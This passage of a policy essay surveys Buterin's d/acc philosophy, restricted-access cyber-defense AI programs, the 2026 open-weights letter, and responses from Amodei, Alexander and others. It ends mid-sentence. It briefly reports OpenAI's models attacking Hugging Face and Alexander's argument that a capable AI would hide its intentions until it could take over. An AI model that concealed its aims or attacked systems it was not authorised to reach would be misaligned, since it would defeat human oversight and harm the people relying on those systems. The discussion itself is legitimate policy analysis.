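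A developer that does this alone may fall behind its competitors. Supporters suggest that companies could write the commitment into their charters, put a safety-focused body in charge of the reserved share, or make a joint agreement through an industry group. They cite OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured for aligning superintelligence. But OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, so the example mostly shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise.

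The proposal doesn't require anyone to release weights. The developer could publish the defenses its models produce, but it would still own the models and have great influence over what counts as defense. The plan also works best when the developer is well ahead of potential attackers, and Buterin distrusts that kind of lead.

### Defense through restricted access

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave selected defenders access to the model instead of releasing it generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access.

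Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. At the price it set for later use, $100 million would pay for the model to write 800 billion tokens, or word fragments. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their list price. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have since fixed both. By late May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. These discoveries protect users only once the flaws are fixed, and Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose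 and patch them.

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, reaches more people and sorts them into tiers. Its Trusted Access scheme had already grown to include thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. OpenAI introduced the current tiers in August 2026 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

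OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Blue access therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, and requires them to attest that their work is authorized.

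OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber has found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, among other discoveries. Google has fixed a serious flaw the model found in Chrome, but OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair the rest. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes a separate effort, Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI offers tools to more than 30 open-source projects. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits address the bottleneck by helping to check the reports and write the fixes.

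Both companies restrict access because the skills that let a model find and fix flaws also let it attack. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. It also said that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them. OpenAI cites the risk that people will misuse models with reduced safeguards, or that the models themselves will misbehave.

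These are good reasons, and the benefits spread far beyond the chosen partners, since anyone who runs Linux gains when its maintainers fix a flaw. But the companies decide who can look for flaws and which software comes first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need such tools. Security workers without approval have to use more restricted models, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were running into high refusal rates.

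This is the defense without decentralization that Buterin warned about, and events in 2026 gave some support to his claim that the center can be a source of danger. OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the episode embarrassing for the company. OpenAI nevertheless gave its Daybreak customers the first access to Astra, an even more capable model, in September. Defenders also depend on whoever has power over the company. Anthropic announced during the year that the US government had ordered it to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October it was offering vetted professionals a successor, Mythos 5.1, after a wait that defenders with their own copy of the weights would have avoided.

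Still, publishing Mythos Preview in April probably would not have served d/acc better. Attackers would have gotten the tool as soon as defenders did, while thousands of flaws were still unpatched. A more decentralized version of Glasswing might let an outside body choose the participants. Anthropic suggests that an independent organization could eventually take over this kind of work.

| Program | Who runs it | What it funds or builds | Who gets access | Open weights |
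|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc | Buterin and a loose community | Clean air, vaccines, cryptography, tools for public debate | Anyone, where projects are open source | Sees small open models as a hedge; wants strict rules for the largest |
| def/acc | Clifford at EF | Defensive startups, with $250,000 each | The startups' customers | No stated position |
| Plurality | Weyl, Tang and volunteers | Tools for deliberation and shared decisions | Anyone | Tools work either way |
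| Societal adaptation | Policy researchers, including Toner | Plans for governments and infrastructure operators | The public, if governments act | Toner supports delayed release |
| Share of models' labor | AI developers, if they agree to it | Safety research and defensive technology | Depends on the developer | Does not require release |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Discovery and repair of software flaws | Selected organizations | Keeps the weights closed |
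| Daybreak | OpenAI | Discovery and repair of software flaws | Approved individuals and organizations | Keeps these models' weights closed |

### What people have delivered under the d/acc name

The first large d/acc event was a one-day summit in November 2024 at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. Buterin introduced the theme in a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). The speakers covered subjects from disease and computer security to neurotechnology, and Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields took a real interest in each other's work. That is a reasonable early success for a coalition, though the attendees already shared many of his values. d/acc has also inspired a small online discussion project, the d/acc research group, which invites people to question and develop the philosophy.

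Balvi's grants are more concrete. In his 2025 essay, Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, and says several grantees are building successful businesses on open source. He doesn't say how much Balvi has spent or how many infections its projects have prevented. It may be too early to count infections prevented, since much of the technology is meant for a future pandemic.

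Some products are already in use. At Edge City, a temporary community in the Thai city of Chiang Mai, people tried an app called Cursive that finds the interests two users share without revealing their other interests. The app uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The trial demonstrated the technology, but in a small and friendly setting.

Buterin's list of progress also includes Community Notes, prediction markets and government identity systems that use zero-knowledge proofs. These have far more users than Cursive, but little of the credit for them belongs to d/acc. Twitter, for instance, launched the forerunner of Community Notes in January 2021, almost three years before Buterin introduced the term d/acc.

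## How accelerationists and open-source advocates received d/acc

In January 2025, Buterin wrote that most of the many responses he had seen to d/acc were positive. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety advocates, even though he wrote the original essay in reply to an accelerationist.

Accelerationists, open-source developers and cryptocurrency enthusiasts want different things, though people often treat them as one camp because they all tend to object to restrictions on access to AI. Followers of e/acc want faster progress, whether or not anyone publishes the model weights. Open-source developers want people to be able to download, inspect and change models, which doesn't commit them to any view on how fast frontier AI should advance. People who work on decentralized AI, many of them from cryptocurrency, want networks of independent computers to do what a few large companies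 do now. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has ties to all three groups. Marc Andreessen co-founded it, it signed the main open-weights letter of 2026, and it invests in cryptocurrency projects.

### Verdon's case against a brake

Buterin tried to win over e/acc by calling d/acc a subspecies of it. In 2023, Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, judged him closer to the accelerationists than to effective altruism, but noted two of his objections to accelerationism. First, he thinks many markets are natural monopolies, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could, so leaving AI to the free market may give it a single owner. Second, he dislikes the accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology, which he argues makes sense only if the strongest power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

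Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, debated these questions for an hour and a half in March 2026 on a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Verdon now runs Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. The other participants were Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, founder of Eliza Labs. The venue was hardly neutral, as a16z's page for the April rebroadcast, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also lists an episode with Lazzarin called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

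The podcast's hosts framed the central question as whether people can steer acceleration or it is beyond their control. The speakers spent about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization before reaching what the episode notes call the core disagreement. They started there because e/acc's supporters base it on physics, arguing that the laws of nature favor the growth of life and intelligence. If they are right, a group that tries to hold back growth will mostly remove itself from the competition.

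Even if physics does favor growth, it doesn't determine whether a country spends its next billion dollars on air filters or on missiles, and d/acc is about choices like that.

Verdon has a better argument, which doesn't depend on physics. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, an analysis from the cryptocurrency site Coincu, summarizes his view that when many groups compete to advance technology, power spreads faster than regulation or technical constraints can concentrate it. He also argues that a society that slows down to build safeguards gives less scrupulous rivals a chance to pull ahead.

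The argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants both decentralization and a way to slow AI down. To stop only the dangerous work, somebody has to decide which work is dangerous, watch everyone who might be doing it, and overrule those who refuse to stop. Whoever does this holds the kind of power that d/acc is supposed to disperse. Buterin's compute pause, a standing ability to cut most of the world's AI computing power, is open to this objection even though he would divide control among several bodies.

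But Verdon's argument is about slowing or stopping technology, which most of d/acc doesn't require. Funding vaccine research or safer software changes which technologies arrive first without making anyone stop their work. Verdon would have to show that this kind of steering also concentrates power or fails, and the history of solar panels, which Buterin cites, suggests that it can work.

Competition is also unlikely to spread power when so few can compete. Coincu notes that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run many of the largest clusters. Coincu presents this as a weakness in Buterin's position, because a blockchain can coordinate people but cannot supply them with chips. It seems at least as damaging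 to Verdon's position, because if only a handful of organizations can afford to compete, faster development doesn't add more competitors. Coincu also notes that the internet spread control over information for a while, until a few platforms concentrated it again.

Buterin and Verdon agree that nobody should have a monopoly on AI. They spent about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, more than twice as long as on whether AI should be slowed down. These subjects are common ground in that Buterin wants such tools for defense and Verdon has no reason to oppose them.

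Buterin may be closer to Verdon on speed than their labels suggest. Coinlive, another cryptocurrency outlet, reports him as saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but would not accept one of four hundred years. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. If it can't, d/acc is mostly reduced to building defenses quickly, which an accelerationist could support without giving anything up.

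The podcast's episode notes define d/acc as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control". That definition leaves out the protective technologies and makes d/acc sound like a slower e/acc. Buterin had complained about this kind of reading a month earlier. In a post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he wrote that his own view is about choosing a direction instead of "embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

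### The argument that openness is a defense

Companies that train open models have rarely responded directly to d/acc. Their most prominent recent statement is an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter. It came eight days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. The signatories warn American policymakers against restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas". Willison reads the letter as an attempt to talk the US government out of banning or limiting open models on safety grounds.

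The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks but think prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, they reason, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Closed models can also be breached or misused, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot notice. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure in any one of them can bring down the whole system. With open models, many teams can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

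If a hospital's security staff rely on a company's model to test their own network, the company can turn down their application or refuse their requests as too dangerous, and it may see confidential details of the network's weaknesses. A government can also cut off their access, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found. With a copy of the weights on their own machines, the staff can keep working without these risks. This is the best argument for openness as a defense, and it fits well with Buterin's distrust of centralized protectors.

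Defenders benefit from having their own copies of a model, but the signatories rely heavily on an analogy with open-source software to argue that defenders benefit more than attackers do. When somebody finds a flaw in an open program, its maintainers fix it, and everyone who installs the update is protected. Keeping the old version doesn't help an attacker, because the updated systems no longer have the flaw. An AI model is different when the problem is that it will help with an attack. Researchers can discover this and the developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker can keep using the old one. Inspection therefore protects people who rely on a model more than it protects people who are attacked with it.

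Open release doesn't automatically remove single points of failure. If ten thousand companies download the same model, no supplier can cut them all off, but they all inherit the same flaws. Having several good open models from different developers would make shared flaws less likely. The signatories may have something like this in mind when they ask for a "plural" frontier.

### Who signed, and what they left out

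Published counts of the signatories differ, mainly because the list kept growing. The State of AI, a newsletter, counted 25 on the first day. Willison gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft claimed more than 270 companies and organizations a day later. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic is the most conspicuous company missing from the list.

Many of the signatories stand to make money from open models:

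- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips, and they can sell more of them if thousands of organizations run models for themselves.
- Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, whichever model their customers choose.
- Together AI, Fireworks AI and Hugging Face have built businesses around open models.
- Uber, Spotify and Siemens buy AI, and competition among developers should make it cheaper for them.
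- Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and General Catalyst invest in start-ups that would rather not pay frontier prices.

The signatories are open about their commercial interests, and spend more of the letter on competition, cost and customer control than on safety. The list also includes Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI, which have defended openness for reasons other than profit. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the length of the list is weak evidence that openness makes people safer, since most of the companies on it had reason to sign either way.

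Signing the letter also required little of them, since it commits no signatory to publishing anything. This helps explain why OpenAI and Google could sign it while keeping their best models closed. A post promoting the letter on its first day, which had eleven million views by that afternoon, said that the world needs closed frontier models as well as open ones.

The letter defends distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, as a normal and widely used technique, and asks policymakers to deal with unlawful copying separately. This was the only part of the letter that surprised Willison. Distillation can help an open developer catch up with a closed one, so more of it may shorten the adaptation window, the time defenders have to prepare. In his reply to the letter, Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

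The signatories don't mention d/acc or use its central distinction. They discuss attackers and defenders, but treat open models as a single category, and would presumably give the same advice about a model that translates medical records and one that is exceptionally good at breaking into power stations. They ask the government for computing power, datasets, software tools and ways to evaluate models, but except perhaps for the evaluations, none of this is specifically for defense.

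The signatories also want protections to be "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the opposite of d/acc. In Buterin's story about the pandemic of 2042, people are safe because they installed air filters years before anybody fell ill. The signatories' concern is fair, since people can use speculative fears to justify almost any restriction. But requiring demonstrated harm means that some people must be hurt before others are protected.

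Some sympathizers have read more support for open AI into d/acc than Buterin expressed. Unchained reported that Buterin "fully endorses" an open-source movement focused on security, and took this as indirect criticism of effective altruists who resist making AI more accessible. But that passage in his essay is only about brain-computer interfaces.

### The d/acc label in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency developers have adopted the name more readily than anyone else. This is unsurprising, because Buterin is one of them and describes d/acc as a way to apply the values behind Ethereum to the wider world. Unchained called d/acc a rebranding of the Ethereum community's existing left-wing libertarianism.

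Their strongest argument is that AI will need infrastructure that no single company controls, and that they know how to build it. In his February 2026 post, Buterin proposed ways for people to use AI models privately, and for AI agents to pay one another, put down security deposits and settle disputes without a company as intermediary. He also wants to use cryptography to check how models behave. A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, let a developer prove that it ran a particular model on a customer's data without revealing the weights. This would give the customer some of the assurance that comes with an open model, though it would not prove that the model is safe.

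Coincu's article lists Bittensor, Akash and Render as projects building the infrastructure Buterin describes. Bittensor pays people in tokens to train and run AI models on a shared network. Akash is a marketplace where anyone can rent out computing power, and Render does something similar for graphics processors. All three might reduce the dominance of the big cloud companies. It is less clear what makes them defensive, because a market in computing power serves anyone who pays, whether they are designing a vaccine or trying to hack a bank.

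Buterin himself criticizes the few who use the d/acc name for offense and, more mildly, a much larger group who are excited about decentralized AI but, in his view, pay too little attention to defense. D/acc's boundaries were loose from the beginning. The program for the d/acc summit at Devcon in 2024 listed decentralized AI as a theme alongside biological defense and physical resilience (Devcon, *d/acc closing panel*, 2024). When Buterin described the event two months later, he named biological, physical, cyber and information defense, plus neurotechnology, but not decentralized AI.

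Buterin prefers tools to autonomous agents, but his work with AI agents makes that distinction harder to maintain, because agents that can hire and pay other agents need less human involvement than agents that can't. In early 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, with partners including Google and Coinbase, launched ERC-8004, a standard for how AI agents find one another, request and pay for jobs, and verify the results. The standard serves decentralization by keeping any one company from owning the marketplace for agents. But it also makes autonomous agents more useful, and Buterin has given reasons for developing them slowly.

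Coincu reports that Verdon and other accelerationists doubt decentralized institutions could oversee AI, because they make decisions too slowly. Votes on a blockchain can take weeks just to reach a quorum. Coincu adds that many such systems give votes in proportion to the tokens people hold, so an AI company could buy influence over the body meant to oversee it. Ethereum's developers have barely begun to work on this problem. When Coincu published its analysis, no formal proposal to change Ethereum dealt directly with AI governance.

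Financial interests also complicate the d/acc label. Coincu notes that the debate between Buterin and Verdon is relevant to the case for investing in AI-related tokens. A project that sells a token benefits from being associated with a respectable philosophy, whether or not the project protects anyone.

### A criticism from outside both movements

Unchained's commentator also argued more broadly that effective altruism and e/acc are two branches of one Silicon Valley ideology, and that the flaws in both lead toward authoritarianism. He exempted d/acc, which he found far more nuanced. He liked its emphasis on democratic decisions and pointed out that Buterin had spent close to a decade trying to reduce his own power over Ethereum. The commentator's sympathies matter because he writes as a veteran of cryptocurrency, and the politics he praises are largely Ethereum's.

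A less friendly critic could extend the charge to d/acc. Buterin expects the main protection against dangerous technology to be more technology, chosen and built by rich donors and programmers. He hopes people will eventually merge with machines, which few voters have asked for. Quadratic funding and open licenses spread some decisions more widely, but they give little say to people who would rather spend the money on something else.

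Buterin seems to take this point seriously. In the remarks Coinlive reported, he said that some people build advanced technology while others in the same city struggle with homelessness, and called this an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" typical of American society. Supplying defensive technology faster doesn't correct that imbalance by itself.

### An open model with skills left out

Accelerationists, open-weight companies and cryptocurrency developers all like the parts of d/acc about building things and spreading power. Most of them held those views before Buterin wrote his essay, so their approval is weak evidence of his influence. He has had much less success persuading them to change by holding back AI capabilities that mainly help attackers.

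In October 2026 Buterin publicly supported Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1, according to *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, a report from Argentina's iProUP. He argued that discriminating between uses of a model is much less bad than discriminating between users. When a developer leaves a skill out, everyone gets the same model. If developers restrict users instead, he fears, people may have to show identification for every interaction, and could become second-, third- or even fourth-class citizens depending on their credentials and nationality. OpenAI's tiers for security workers are a mild version of what worries him. He also wants people to have as much time as possible to review old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive.

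The company's earlier model, Kimi K3, had similar omissions, iProUP reports. In a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading closed American models. Some of that gap may be because K3 is less capable overall, so the effect of the omissions is unclear from the scores. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open model until June.

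This is the nearest that a major open-weight developer has come to using d/acc's distinction, though Moonshot may just have wanted to avoid blame for an attack. It also brings Buterin into conflict with the July letter. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and a model with its offensive skills removed doesn't meet that standard. It is less useful to a security team that wants to test its own network by attacking it. Buterin accepts this drawback to gain time, but he still supports openness. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that in December he again argued for broader access to open-weight AI, alongside more capacity for defense. How much time Moonshot's choice gains depends on how hard it is to restore the missing skills, because anyone who downloads the weights can try.

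## How AI safety advocates received d/acc

AI safety advocates already knew the main principle of d/acc, since Buterin had taken it from their literature. Most who responded to his 2023 essay liked it, but many doubted that building defenses would be enough. By 2026 this doubt mattered in practice, because capable open models were coming out and people had to decide how to respond.

### First reactions

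*AISN #27*, a December 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, opened with a summary of the essay. The center is an American nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter described Buterin as more nuanced than Andreessen and recommended him to readers who worry about catastrophe. It reported his unease about government control of AI without disputing it.

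In the same issue, they criticized a bill from US senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Its main rules would not have applied to many general-purpose models, including GPT-4, and officials could have kept a system off the market only if its developer had deliberately broken the rules. So the writers liked decentralized defense and also wanted the government to be able to stop a company from deploying a model. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, later co-wrote the nonproliferation plan that Toner criticized.

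In online discussions among safety researchers and effective altruists, some readers welcomed d/acc as a label that both sides might accept. One thought Buterin had done more to calm the fight with e/acc than Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. Another replied that Buterin was better placed to do so because accelerationists respected him and he shared many of their hopes.

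Others were wary. One reader agreed with much of the essay but had mixed feelings about anybody trying to found a movement. Another asked how people could unite behind 10,000 words on so many subjects, and invited others to sum up d/acc in a paragraph without reading each other's attempts, to see whether they had all taken the same idea from the essay. The worry was reasonable, since the definition of d/acc given on a16z's podcast in 2026 left out the defensive technologies.

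The most important objection was that the d/acc label excludes people who think society must also slow some technologies down. One person who had welcomed Buterin's essay as offering a shared label then clarified that they meant the attempt was worthwhile, not that it had succeeded. Another reader pointed out that people had lived with Buterin's reassuring examples, such as smog, acid rain and ozone depletion, for years before solving them. Nobody could solve the problem afterward if the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI killed everyone.

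### The 80,000 Hours interview

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, he introduced the essay as rare in winning praise from both people who want to speed up AI and people who are frightened of it. He thought it might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly.

The claim is true of the essay's general tone, but sharing a link doesn't show that Andreessen accepted Buterin's exception for AI. In 2026 his firm signed an open-weights letter that doesn't distinguish defensive from offensive capabilities. On the other side, the Center for AI Safety still wanted enforceable rules. Both camps found the essay reasonable, but there is little sign that either changed its policies because of it.

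Wiblin told Buterin that a cynic might say everybody loved the essay because it hadn't chosen a side, when the real question was whether technology's good record or AI's unusual danger should drive policy. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension. He said many people who build technology aren't simply maximizing profit, so an argument can change what they choose to build without any new law. He thought he could do more good by persuading them than by arguing for faster or slower development. This is a good defense of the essay, but in making it Buterin conceded that he wasn't trying to settle the question that most divided his readers.

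Buterin and Wiblin gave similar estimates of the risk. Buterin had lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction from about 10 percent to 8 or 9, partly because AI had progressed more slowly over the previous year than many people expected. Wiblin put it at around 10 percent, which he called almost "maximally inconvenient". He reasoned that the benefits of speed would clearly win if the chance were one in a thousand and that carrying on would be crazy if it were one in two, but that between 1 and 10 percent it is hard to know. This may explain some of d/acc's appeal, since it mostly avoids the choice between speed and caution, which suits people who find that choice close. It has less to offer campaigners for a pause who think disaster is likely.

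Wiblin suspected that a disagreement about trust in authority lay behind the technical one about rogue AI. He had grown up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government and could see central control as the lesser evil. Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia". He added that distrust of central control isn't confined to American libertarians, because governments fear each other too. People might accept their own government controlling the most powerful AI, but few would agree to give that control to a randomly chosen major power.

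Wiblin hoped that people share the same fears and only rank them differently, in which case they should be able to find policies that address all of them. But he admitted that he could not name a safety policy that would satisfy people who trust no authority. Buterin again suggested exempting models that run on consumer hardware, which he expected to win over some people but far from everyone. He also liked the British government's approach at the time, which was to learn how to evaluate models before regulating them. A government that acts too early may be accused of raising a false alarm, but waiting relies on some warning coming before it is too late, and Buterin conceded that nobody knows whether one will.

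Wiblin was least convinced by the plan to merge with machines. He said that if you wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, you wouldn't build an aircraft around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. He expected competition to push humans out of human-machine hybrids for the same reason. Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify, and that people already build AI around humans in a sense, by training it on human writing. He acknowledged that this might hold only in the short term.

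### Nielsen and the recipes for ruin

Two days after the essay appeared, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) discussed it in more detail in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. He liked that Buterin managed tensions between safety, markets and equality without claiming that any one should override the others. He was also uneasy about arguments for slowing technology, though he thought people were rather good at giving up dangerous products such as asbestos and leaded fuel, even when they were very profitable.

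Nielsen asked how society would make safety profitable. He wrote that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Higher profits would conflict with Buterin's preference for publishing vaccine recipes, unless a government paid a large prize for an open vaccine.

Nielsen also doubted that openness gives ordinary people much control. His web browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he has to use it as it is. Very few people have the skill to modify such software, and fewer have the time. An AI assistant might do the programming for them, but Nielsen thought that even describing exactly what you want is a difficult skill. Open model weights likewise benefit a hospital with good engineers more than they benefit a patient.

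He added his largest worry in an update a day later. People have usually dealt with dangerous technologies through what he calls a governance feedback loop, in which a worse threat provokes a stronger response. He approved of d/acc as a way to strengthen this loop. But he thinks there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. No government could control such a technology once the knowledge spread, so the only protection would be for nobody to learn how to make it.

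If no such recipes exist, Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible. If they do, he calls it a good start that leaves the main long-run problem unsolved. Nobody knows whether they exist, so the argument is hard to use. It does suggest that open models capable of original science pose a particular danger, because they might find a recipe for anyone who asked. Keeping the weights private would reduce the number of people who could ask, but a company's own researchers could still discover one by accident.

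### Defense alongside limits

These responses add up to a fairly consistent position. Safety advocates think people should build better vaccines, secure software and the rest, whatever happens with AI. They don't think this removes the need for limits on developing or releasing the most dangerous systems. Their main objections to relying on defense alone are these:

- Dangerous AI may arrive before the defenses do, which Buterin accepted in the interview as a fair criticism.
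- During a rapid takeoff, a small advantage in intelligence could become a decisive advantage in attack.
- It may be much easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to train one to protect them from manipulation.
- AI may favor large organizations, because copies of one system can coordinate more cheaply than human employees can.
- Some technologies that small groups can use, such as solar panels, still need large groups to manufacture them.
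- People may abandon d/acc's values once they have strong incentives to build something else.

AI safety advocates disagree about what limits they want. Some would pause AI now because they expect adequate protection to take years. Others who take catastrophe seriously oppose a pause, partly because the global institutions needed to enforce it might produce a permanent tyranny, which is close to Buterin's fear. Some safety-minded researchers also favor open weights. EleutherAI, which signed the July 2026 letter, uses open models to study how language models work internally.

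### Amodei's conditions for open models

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign that letter. Dario Amodei gave his reasons in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

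Amodei opposes the ban because he thinks it would address neither of the dangers that worry him. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argues that this danger has nothing to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. His other fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open models may well be riskier here, because they are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. But the ban would apply to legitimate American businesses, so it would be unlikely to stop terrorists.

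He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and would allow their release. In place of a ban, he wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation. He thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but can't give it a better model than the best American one. He also wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before anybody releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

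Amodei doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails, which is the most important question for open weights. Presumably the developer would have to fix the model or withhold it. An open model would find the same test harder to pass, because its developer couldn't respond to a bad result with filters and bans and would have to make the model itself safe. Amodei hopes research can narrow the gap, and points to work by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training models in modules.

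He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. He writes that defending against it would take years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine program.

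Better defenses ought to change Amodei's answer on biology. He is worried because defense is slow, and in Buterin's story of 2042 most of it is already in place. But a test before release measures only how much a model can help an attacker, not whether defenses such as clean air are in place. To take d/acc seriously, regulators would have to adjust the passing mark as society became better protected, which Amodei does not discuss. Biological defenses would also do little about his greater fear, a hostile state with the most powerful AI. He wants the right country to stay ahead, while Buterin is reluctant to trust any country with a large lead.

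Anthropic would gain from some of Amodei's recommendations, since less distillation and fewer chips in China would weaken the company's competitors. In reply to the charge of self-interest, he says that protecting American AI companies was never his goal, and he did reject the ban that would have protected them most directly. Outsiders can also test his claim about biology, whatever his motives.

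### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the safety movement, took a more permissive view in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August. He found Amodei's statement ambiguous. He noted that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, so support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" might soon cover very few of the best ones.

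Alexander describes himself as neutral on open weights, and reports that most AI safety organizations have quietly been neutral too. He knew of none that had made opposing open weights a main part of its campaigning. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but they treated this as a regrettable side effect. He would let developers keep publishing weights for now, though he doubts that this can last.

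His argument depends on whether a danger gives a warning before it becomes catastrophic. He thinks the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. Safety advocates have limited political influence, so he thinks they should use it only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. An AI takeover meets this condition, because a smart AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Hacking doesn't meet it, because if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses.

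He also worries relatively little about takeover by an open model, because companies don't know how to align their closed models either, so hobbyists wouldn't be undoing a solution that already existed. If the companies do solve alignment, he thinks their lead of about six months over open models would give their aligned AIs time to warn people and prepare. He had opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he then expected AI to consist of algorithms that might leak and let anyone with a copy become a frontier lab. Now that training takes so much computing power, he thinks people can use an open model but not improve on it. That is somewhat too strong, since people often fine-tune open models, but few of them could train the next generation.

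Bioterrorism is the hard case for his argument. He observes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it and that the incidents Wikipedia lists have a median of zero deaths. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people to be enough to provoke a ban. He acknowledges the best reply, that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so nobody may attempt one while AI's help is still modest.

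A simple model shows how much depends on the frequency of attacks. Suppose that revealing attempts happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and that AI needs T years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of getting no warning is then:

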